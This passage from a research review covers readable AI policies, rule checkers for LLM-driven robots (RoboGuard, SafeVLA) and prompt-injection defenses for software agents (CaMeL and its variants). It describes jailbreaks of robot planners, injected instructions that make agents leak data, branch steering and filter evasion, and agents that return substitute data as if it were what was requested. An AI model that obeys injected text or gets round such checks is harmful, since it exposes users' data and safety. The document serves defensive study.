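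A concept score of about 60 is still poor for a safety-critical system. The score was low partly because annotators had often labeled the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present.

Labeling also takes a lot of work. *CDE* (2025), which trains agents with the help of concepts, notes that the right concepts can vary between environments. An earlier method it describes reduces the work by getting labels from a vision-language model. CDE treats such a model's output as unreliable guidance and doesn't base actions on it directly.

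*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes a less demanding alternative that makes the confusion visible without removing it. A network that can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights should give each a probability of one half, so that the user knows not to rely on either. The ambulance could then slow down when its predictions are uncertain, as Waymo's cars now do when they may be in a construction zone.

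Finally, researchers can test a concept by changing it and watching what the agent does. *Prism* (2026) adds a bottleneck to an agent that plays the board game Go, without measurably reducing its playing strength. The agent won every game against GnuGo, a relatively weak Go program. When the researchers substituted random moves in the roughly 15 percent of positions where one concept was active, it won only 52 percent of games. The same test on most other concepts made little difference. This test can show that a concept matters to an agent's play, but not that the concept's name is accurate.

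### How far parity extends

Since 2025, language models have made readable policies much cheaper to produce. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write a short Python program for each of six Atari games, then revise it after seeing how it played. The best program for Pong aims the paddle at

target = ball height + 5 × vertical speed of the ball

and moves only if the paddle is more than 4 pixels from the target. An earlier version aimed at the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The new one won by 18. The program never mentions the opponent, so making the opponent invisible wouldn't affect its choices, and anyone can confirm this by reading a few lines.

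These programs beat a deep agent trained for 20 million steps in three of the six games and lost in the other three. They needed far less practice. Finding the Pong program took about 25,000 steps.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) reports a broader test in which a coding agent, without human help, wrote rule-based programs to play 57 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human's score, the programs had a median of 0.83, while two versions of PPO had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. The programs' median is slightly inflated because it uses whichever type of input worked better in each game. The programs did relatively well in games such as Bowling and Tennis, but PPO was much stronger in others, including Road Runner and Video Pinball.

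PPO is also a modest baseline. Blüml and colleagues note that other deep agents have reached superhuman scores in every Atari game. The readable programs have therefore matched PPO, a common deep method, on typical games, but they have not matched the best deep agents.

Difficulty also grows with the number of quantities a policy has to consider. Kohler and colleagues distilled deep agents into about 40,000 small policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. Some fairly readable ones solved Pong, which had 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17, but none solved Seaquest, which had 180. On average, the small policies performed worse than the originals on Atari games and simulated robots. But in Pong, only the simpler policies solved the game, perhaps because they were less prone to overfitting.

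A larger program may perform better, but people will find it harder to follow. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains readable programs to schedule jobs, reports this tradeoff and limits its programs to a depth of four. Some of the newer controllers are only partly readable for the same reason. For HalfCheetah, Ahmed and colleagues' program computes 14 quantities with clear meanings, such as forward speed, and combines them using 84 fitted weights to drive six motors. A reader can understand each quantity without being able to predict how the robot will move.

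The scores for simulated robots also need careful interpretation. Ahmed and colleagues' humanoid controller outscored two methods that plan with a learned model, but it earned its points by staying upright and ended up about 44 centimeters behind its starting point. Weng's programs for HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot scored in the usual range for deep agents, but they used a physics simulator to plan ahead at every step. A real robot would need an accurate model of its own body and surroundings to plan this way.

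Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves, shows another limit. Weng's best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 stored actions. Anyone can read the list, but it contains no rule for what to do if the game plays out differently.

Perception remains the hardest part to write by hand. Ahmed and colleagues' programs receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Some of Weng's programs find objects by color, which works for simple game graphics. But Weng can't imagine a program recognizing the everyday photographs in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, without a neural network. For robots, Weng suggests small networks for perception and readable code for rules and safety limits. Engineers would then have to check that the network labels as obstacles the same things the rules are meant to cover.

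## Robots whose plans are checked against written rules

Many robots that follow instructions in ordinary language use a language model as the planner. If a user asks the robot to find somewhere to sit, the model picks skills from a list, such as "go to a region" or "inspect an object", and other software, much of it learned, carries them out. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Thea. Its language model reads a symbolic map of the scene, calls one skill, receives the result and chooses the next.

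An inspector can't read the constraints out of such a planner, so some designers put them in a separate component that every plan or command has to pass. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a layer of rules between the planner and the motors of a simulated arm. The layer blocked every invalid action, and the arm completed all its tasks in 100 trials per condition. They note that the perfect blocking follows from the design, since the layer only applies fixed rules. Deciding what to forbid is harder when the rule is "do not harm anyone" and the robot is in a building nobody described in advance.

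### Rules about time and order

A program can check a plan only if the rules are in a formal language. Roboticists often use *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F "at some point", X "at the next step" and U "until". An exclamation mark means "not". This rule forbids a region:

G(!goto(region_1))

The robot must never go to region 1. The next rule requires an order of actions:

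!place(apple, bowl) U clean(bowl)

The robot must not put the apple in the bowl until it has cleaned the bowl. The "until" operator, U, also requires the robot to clean the bowl at some point, even if it never touches the apple. An engineer who cares only about the order needs a weaker operator, and a reader without training in logic could easily miss the difference.

To check a plan, a program converts each formula into a small machine with a few states. The states for the order rule are "not yet clean", "clean" and "violated". Cleaning the bowl moves the machine from "not yet clean" to "clean". If the robot places the apple before the bowl is clean, the machine moves to "violated" and stays there whatever the robot does next. The plan passes if the machine ends in "clean".

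### How RoboGuard applies general rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which is designed to turn general rules into formulas like these. In the main tests, people wrote three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. They also supplied a description of the robot's skills.

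As the robot moves, its perception software builds a map of regions, the paths between them, and the objects the robot can reach from each region. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule step by step, and writes formulas about particular places. If region 1 contains a construction area, it might write the first formula above. This model never receives the user's request, so a user can't persuade it to ignore the rules.

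An ordinary program then combines the formulas into one specification and checks the plan against it. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a formula that stopped the robot from approaching.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last step as following the proposed plan as far as the rules allow. But their printed algorithm either accepts the whole plan or discards it and returns the safety specification, so one forbidden stop in a ten-step plan would also eliminate the nine harmless steps.

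The output provably satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. As with Simplex, engineers can therefore replace the planner without redoing the proof. But the proof does not show that the formulas, which a language model wrote, correctly express the intended rules.

### Fewer unsafe plans

The main tests used 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environments. The planner received some as plain requests and others with manipulative text meant to bypass the language model's own refusals. Adaptive attackers could also revise their text after seeing how RoboGuard responded.

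| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, fixed manipulative text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, automated attack adapted to RoboGuard | – | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |

The widely quoted fall from 92 percent to under 2.5 percent is therefore correct, but it applies to a planner under attack. Without an attack, the planner already refused nearly all harmful requests. The 5.2 percent figure is for attackers who could see both the map and RoboGuard's formulas. In a smaller test with 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

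The perfect score on harmless tasks is weaker evidence, because most of these tasks were as simple as finding a seat or checking whether a door was closed, and an overcautious set of formulas would rarely have interfered. A somewhat harder supplementary test combined disaster-response rules with harmless tasks such as looking for a fire or injured people. The robot again completed all the harmless tasks, and unsafe plans fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent.

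Each check requires one extra query to a language model and about 4,330 tokens (word fragments). Ravichandran and colleagues consider this overhead small enough to run the checks while the robot works.

### A learned model writes the rules

Since the checking program enforces the formulas exactly, RoboGuard's failures came from missing or wrong formulas. In some tests, the translating model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. Ravichandran and colleagues kept the checking program the same and varied the translating model. When they removed its step-by-step reasoning, the share of attacks that succeeded in an office building rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. When they also made its output more random, the share rose to 25.7 percent.

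Other studies also find that the difficult part is connecting a formula to the right objects. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that language models can translate sentences very well when placeholders stand in for the objects, but that these scores are too optimistic because they omit the step of matching each phrase to a real object. On the complex requirements in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o got 8.3 percent right, or 14.7 percent after seeing five examples, and the best system got 27.8 percent. The language models' most common error was a well-formed formula with a wrong or invented name.

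Those requirements are much harder than "stay out of region 1", and GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to what current robots would do. The type of error matters more than the scores. A program can catch an invented name by looking it up on the map. But if the spill is in region 1 and the formula forbids region 7, every later step will work correctly and the robot will still drive through the spill.

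In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replace free text generation with a series of questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Their translator is at least as accurate as the best language models that run locally, and uses up to ten times less time and energy. Restricting the answers should rule out malformed formulas, but the translator can still choose the wrong answer.

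A formula can also name the right place and still miss the point. For rules against obstructing a region, RoboGuard's instructions to the translating model suggest

G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a)))

where the arrow means "implies". This is supposed to make the robot move on after it goes to region a. Read literally, it only requires a later action other than going to a. A robot could drive to an emergency exit, report that it has arrived and stay there, because reporting is a different action. People can find this mistake by reading the formula, but only if they notice that it refers to commands and not to the robot's position.

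### Hazards missing from the map

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a survey published in November 2026, points out that a planner "cannot enforce a constraint about a hazard that perception missed", or one that perception attached to the wrong object. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. The survey adds that modules may fail in the same ways, as Waymo's driving model and validation layer might. In RoboGuard's tests, the planner and the translating model were both based on GPT-4o and read the same map, so if one overlooked a hazard, the other easily could too.

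Enforcing rules about the order of actions also requires knowing whether each action worked. Wang and colleagues note that software reports success or failure after each command, but a robot that closes its gripper isn't told whether it is holding a cup. Suppose a robot succeeds in cleaning a bowl 85 percent of the time. If the checker treats every attempt as a success, 15 percent of the bowls will be dirty when the robot puts an apple in them. If a separate evaluator judges each attempt correctly 90 percent of the time, about 2 percent of the bowls it passes will be dirty.

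*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models plan safely when they can't see everything. A simulated one-armed robot does household tasks and has to move around to find objects. Some constraints require steps to happen in a certain order, such as cleaning the bowl before putting the apple in it. Others set a deadline, such as turning off a faucet within three steps. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the whole task without breaking any constraint.

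OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 28 percent of attempts when the instructions stated the constraints, but in only 1.33 percent, or one attempt in 75, when it had to infer them. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 24 percent to zero. Letting GPT-5 mini go straight to objects it had not yet seen raised its success rate with stated constraints from 24 to 36 percent, so having to search for objects accounts for part of the difficulty.

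The benchmark has only 25 tasks, and stronger models have appeared since. Unfinished tasks also count as failures, so a low score doesn't mean the robot was dangerous in every failed attempt. Still, the large drop in scores when constraints go unstated supports having a separate component work them out. RoboGuard's translating model also has to infer constraints, but it starts from explicit safety rules and doesn't have to finish a household task.

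SPOC's deadlines also show a limit of checkers that only block actions. In temporal logic, with | for "or", the faucet rule is roughly

G(turn_on(faucet) → (X turn_off(faucet) | XX turn_off(faucet) | XXX turn_off(faucet)))

A robot can obey any list of prohibitions by standing still. But if it has just turned on a faucet, standing still breaks a rule that requires it to turn the faucet off. With rules like this, the component that rejects a bad plan must also be able to produce one that follows the rules.

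### Training safety into the robot's policy

A plan checker approves "pick up the bowl" without knowing whether the robot's elbow will hit a bottle on the way. The motion often comes from a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One way to make it safer is to change its training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained such a model to

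maximize J(reward), subject to J(costᵢ) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i

where J is the expected total over an attempt and bᵢ is a budget for violations. People define what counts as a violation, such as knocking over fragile items or touching a hot stove. The training program gives each type of violation a price, which rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls when it stays below.

Across three household tasks, the safer model's total violation cost was 83.58 percent lower than that of a model trained only to succeed, and its success rate was about 3 percentage points higher. Its violation cost was also lower when the task was impossible, averaging 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the other model.

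However, the budget limits only the average, so any particular violation can still happen. When finding and fetching an object, SafeVLA still had an average cost of about 8 per attempt, and changing the colors in the scene raised it to about 15. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a learned estimate of which situations are still safe, and reports a cost 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 points higher. As with CaRL's reward formula, only tests can show whether a network trained with either method follows what people wrote.

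### Limiting each motion

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts SafeVLA's training with the alternative, a safety filter on each movement. *VLSA*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), presents one such filter, called AEGIS. Like Yang and colleagues' filter, it limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, in this case with its hand. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, and a detector locates it. *WBAG*, by Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), extends the protection to the whole arm and any object it is holding, and takes into account all the obstacles the system can identify.

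| Method | Safety without and with it | Task success without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, checks plans | unsafe plans carried out under attack: 92.3%, 2.3% | harmless tasks: 100%, 100% |
| SafeVLA, changes training | violation cost per attempt: 20.9, 3.4 | 78%, 81% |
| AEGIS, limits hand motions | attempts without a collision: 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| WBAG, limits whole-arm motions | attempts without disturbing other objects: 21.3%, 97.4% | 58.6%, 60.1% |

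The tests differ too much to rank all four methods, but none of the methods lowered average task success. AEGIS raised it because collisions had often ruined the task, for example by knocking an obstacle in front of the target. On long tasks, though, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, where the policy behaved erratically. This failure comes from how the filter and the policy interact, and training the policy with the filter on might reduce it.

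Perception errors caused most of the remaining collisions. The vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, or the detector got an obstacle's position wrong or underestimated its size. Sometimes a part of the arm that the filter didn't cover hit something.

Zhen and colleagues also show that a crude constraint can reduce how often a robot completes tasks safely. In their tests, robots with a filter that protected only the hand safely completed 55.6 percent of tasks when the filter accounted for one obstacle, and 46.3 percent when it accounted for all of them. With more precise models of the shapes of the arm, the objects and the load, the rate was 59.4 percent. WBAG's formal guarantee doesn't cover the moment of grasping, and the version they tested uses approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

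A motion filter must also be told which objects the robot is supposed to touch, or it will keep the gripper away from a bowl the robot should pick up. In Zhen and colleagues' tests, the simulator supplied this information. The tests in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) took even the obstacles' positions from the simulator. On a real robot, a learned model would probably have to identify the objects to exempt from the instruction and the camera image. If the model exempted the wrong object, the filter would let the arm hit that object.

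## Software agents that run language models inside an explicit program

A language model can also plan for an agent that works entirely in software, such as an assistant that reads email, edits files and pays bills. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant and tells it to forward all of the user's messages. The model may obey, even though the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. This is *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads acts as an instruction. Willison (2025), the programmer who named the problem, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as a single stream of text. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that text and ignore them in the rest.

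Developers can train another model to detect hostile text, but Willison argues that catching 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) instead presents CaMeL, a system that lets a language model read hostile text but limits what can happen as a result.

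### Sending Bob a document

In the main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do, so anyone who can edit the notes can try to give it instructions.

In CaMeL, a *planning model* receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

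```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("name of the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A separate *reading model* answers the two questions about the notes. It has no tools, so it can only return an address and a title.

Willison (2023) proposed this division of labor in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it is still vulnerable, because if someone changes the address in the notes, the program will follow its plan exactly and send the document to a stranger.

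CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags, so the address carries the tags of the notes. This is called *provenance tracking*. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. For example, the policy might allow an email only if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment, and otherwise have the interpreter ask the user.

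| Change to the notes | What the reading model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | Bob's address and the right title | the program sends the document |
| an order to delete files | at worst, a wrong address or title | no deletion, because the program contains no such step |
| a stranger's address | the stranger's address | the interpreter stops and asks the user |
| the title of another document that Bob may read | the wrong title | the program sends the wrong document |

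The interpreter assigns the tags, so a sentence in the notes claiming that the user has verified an address does not change them. *SPILLWAY* (2026) reports that false information of this kind defeats most of the defenses in earlier tests, but not CaMeL's strict policy.

### What the design guarantees

In CaMeL, the transparent part is the program that calls the learned parts, with a safety filter at each tool call. People write the interpreter and the policies, and can read them in advance. A language model writes a new program for each request, so people can read the program only after the user has made the request. Extracting data from text is also learned. Unlike CaMeL's policies, the formulas that RoboGuard enforces come from a language model.

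*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent makes only tool calls that appear in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Text that the agent reads can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. If the designers have written policies, every tool call must also satisfy them. As with Simplex, the guarantee holds even if the learned component's output (here, the output of the model that reads the text) is entirely wrong.

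This design doesn't ensure that the planning model understood the request, that the extracted data are true or that the policy is sensible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines this limit by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in the text it reads. An attack succeeds if it makes the real agent release something that the plan never releases. Sending Bob his document is acceptable by this standard because the user's plan requires it.

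The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to do this. When a condition depends on a secret, a variable can reveal the secret by staying unchanged, but the interpreter tags only the assignments it carries out. The interpreter can also treat an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserts it into a longer text. This second flaw seems more worrying in practice, since programs often insert values into text. CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter enforces the rules, and its developers call formal verification an important next step. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter has such a proof, checked by computer.

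### Task success on AgentDojo

Most measurements use *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment with 629 security tests and 97 tasks such as managing email, banking and booking travel. According to the latest version of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL solves 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

The loss in performance varies with the model. With GPT-4o, CaMeL's developers reported a success rate of 53.6 percent, while Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured 83.0 percent for the undefended agent. CaMeL's developers also found that it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

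Later tests show that the policies cause much of the loss in performance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Garby and colleagues reran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
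| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another full run, in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, an account number has to pass from the file to the payment tool. A fraudster's account number would take the same route, so a policy that blocks the fraud also blocks the task unless someone approves the payment.

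But some attacks fail only because the agent does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that CaMeL's programs often retrieved the information they needed and then stopped before completing the task.

Garby and colleagues also estimated how much protection comes from the fixed plan alone. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include. Policies could matter in the other 47, but even without them, CaMeL resisted all 141 attacks of this kind with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. The policies therefore prevented very few attacks on this benchmark, and they roughly halved task success. They would probably be more valuable against an attacker who knew about the fixed plan and focused on changing the data.

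### Planning before reading

In CaMeL, the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. An ordinary agent can find the date by looking at a calendar entry, but CaMeL's planning model needs a description beforehand of whether the calendar returns a sentence, a list or a record with a field called "date". Like CaMeL's developers before them, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description in their tests. They consider it a modest, one-time job, which seems right for a calendar. It's harder for web pages, whose owners can change the layout at any time.

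A more serious difficulty is that the program can respond only to situations the planning model anticipated. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks in their tests to this. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program continued as if it had received the data it requested. The substitution may have been a reasonable attempt to help, but the interface failed because the program had no step for checking what it received.

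Some requests can't have a fixed plan. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) classify tasks by how much the user leaves open. "Change my address to 12 Elm Street" specifies everything. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but leaves the amount and the recipient to the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the actions open, so nobody can write the plan without reading the list. Tasks of this last type suit CaMeL least, and they were also the most vulnerable in the paper's tests of an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Standard attacks succeeded in 88 percent of cases for these tasks, compared with 43 to 64 percent for the other types.

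A planning model can write a program that defeats the purpose of the restriction. One of the banking tasks was to read a file and follow its instructions. Garby and colleagues found that the planning model sometimes wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it specified. Anyone could read this program, and the interpreter ran it correctly, but the file's contents controlled the agent's actions. With policies turned off, attacks succeeded in two such runs.

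One option is to accept that the agent can't do some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### False data and too many approvals

Extracted data can be false even when the plan and the tags are correct. If someone changes a bill from $90 to $900, the false amount carries the same tags as the true one because both come from the same file. The proof about the rescue robot had the same limit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that checks on actions don't stop misleading text. A hostile document can cause the model to write a false summary without triggering any forbidden tool call, and the user may act on that summary.

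When a policy blocks an action, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it. Willison worries that users who constantly receive such requests will start approving everything. He points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. Nuisance warnings posed a similar problem on the F-16. *Adaptive Evaluation* also notes that an attacker can try to influence the user's decision, so an approval request partly restores the weakness that the fixed plan removed.

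Garby and colleagues reduce the need for approvals in their own agent, Randori. Its planning model can *endorse* a particular use of untrusted data when it writes the program. For example, it can allow the amount in a bill to reach the payment tool because the user asked it to pay that bill. It must do this before it reads any outside data, so an attacker can't use that data to influence the endorsement. Randori also tests its program on made-up data and corrects any errors before running it for real.

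With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. With two other models, removing endorsements reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26.

Across all three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking endorsements would have stopped these attacks, but also legitimate payments of the same kind. The results cover only 16 tasks, so the exact success rates are uncertain. Endorsement also gives a learned model some of the authority that CaMeL reserves for written policies, although an inspector can find each endorsement in the program.

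### Agents that instruct other agents

Many systems now have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe when every agent uses CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent, summarize it, and have a notification agent send the summary to a colleague. The researchers hid an instruction in the database.

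The database agent and the coordinator treated the hidden instruction as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

This is an especially clear interface failure, because each agent had kept its own guarantee. The sender handled the text as data, but the receiver treated it as a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, control-flow integrity can't hold for a whole system of this kind if it has more than one agent and any tool returns untrusted data.

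Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions but never receives the data, although its program can use them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keep their tags when they pass between agents.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks for each model and setup. No policies were in force.

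| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the strongest models. Models that plan better therefore seem to lose less task success by committing to a plan early. Better planning wouldn't necessarily reduce the loss from policies, which forbid some actions however good the plan is.

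### Planning for an unseen screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents seem least suited to the approach, because almost every click depends on what the screen shows. The planning model still writes the entire program before the agent looks at the screen. The program repeatedly queries a vision model about what is visible, checks the answer against an expected condition, such as "a login page is open", and chooses a branch.

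These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and about half of their steps never run. That makes them harder for a person to review, even though each line is still readable. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and a variant that called the planning model again after every step used 29.6 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues say their design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28 percent, in a single attempt. A user who gets only one attempt should expect something closer to 28 percent, although the unprotected agent might not have solved all 109 tasks a second time either.

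The fixed program prevents an attacker from adding new actions, but a false observation can still make it take the wrong branch. For example, if an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the vision model may report a notice and the program then clicks the ad. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They tried comparing the screen with the web page's code and asking a second model to confirm what was visible, but their attacks got past both checks.

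A written policy is also harder to apply here. The command "send this file to Bob" names an action and a recipient, so a rule can refer to both. "Click at position 412, 300" might close a window or confirm a purchase. To apply a rule about purchases, software would first have to interpret the screen, probably with a learned model.

### Whether a simple filter is enough

Bhagwatkar and colleagues question whether agents need such an elaborate design. They put a language model between the tools and an ordinary agent and told it to rewrite each tool's output to remove any suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent with this filter completed 74.1 percent of ordinary tasks, about 20 percentage points more than CaMeL's published result, and no attacks succeeded. The filter also did well on three other benchmarks.

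Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too weak. Many of the attacks use fixed, conspicuous phrases. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs, so even an agent that ignores the attack fails the task. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forces hostile tools into the agent's selection. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.25 percent.

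The paper's stronger test on the Slack tasks combined more deceptive standard attacks with an attacker that could revise its text after each failure. These attacks got past the filter 30 percent of the time and past another filter, PromptArmor, 75.5 percent of the time.

Even on the standard attacks, where the filter did well, it missed 0.47 percent. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 500 hostile emails would have about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through.

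Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in other filters. PIGuard blocked every standard attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of attacks succeeded once an automated attacker could adapt its wording. If CaMeL's policies are right, rewording doesn't help against it in the same way, because its interpreter checks where a value came from rather than how the text sounds. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses Ma and colleagues tested, but it also reduced ordinary task success the most on four of the five models.

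Ma and colleagues didn't test the filter from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, so we still lack a direct comparison under the same adaptive attack. For now, a filter seems reasonable for an assistant whose mistakes are minor and reversible, while the case for a fixed plan and written policies is stronger when one wrong action could empty a bank account. Designers can also combine the two, as in the architecture that *On the Relative Security* describes, where a filter can clean the text before a model reads it. The filter might then reduce how often hostile text misleads the model, and the fixed plan would limit the damage when it does.

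## Proposals for advanced AI with an explicit world model and specification

CaMeL can check where an email is going because its interpreter tracks the address. Checking whether an action would hurt someone is harder, since software first has to predict the action's effects. Two prominent proposals for advanced AI therefore combine written constraints with an explicit world model. Nobody has built either one in full, so the support for them is still mainly theoretical.

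### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, or other quantitative evidence, that the AI meets the specification. In a simple case, the result has the form

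P(violation | world model) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest acceptable risk, which should ideally come from public deliberation.

One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates a molecule's structure to disease, and the specification limits the risk that a sequence could help someone make a pathogen. Before the machine makes a requested sequence, the verifier has to show that the sequence's risk is below that limit.

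Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a failure that someone else finds later. For example, developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their paper compares the situation to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped engineers reduce that rate to under 0.4 percent.

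Each component can be more or less rigorous, so they rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | a black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
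| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for a few simple properties | test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | formal logic with some learned terms | an automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | parts that AI wrote and people audited | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
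| 6 | – | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | a search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | everything people want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
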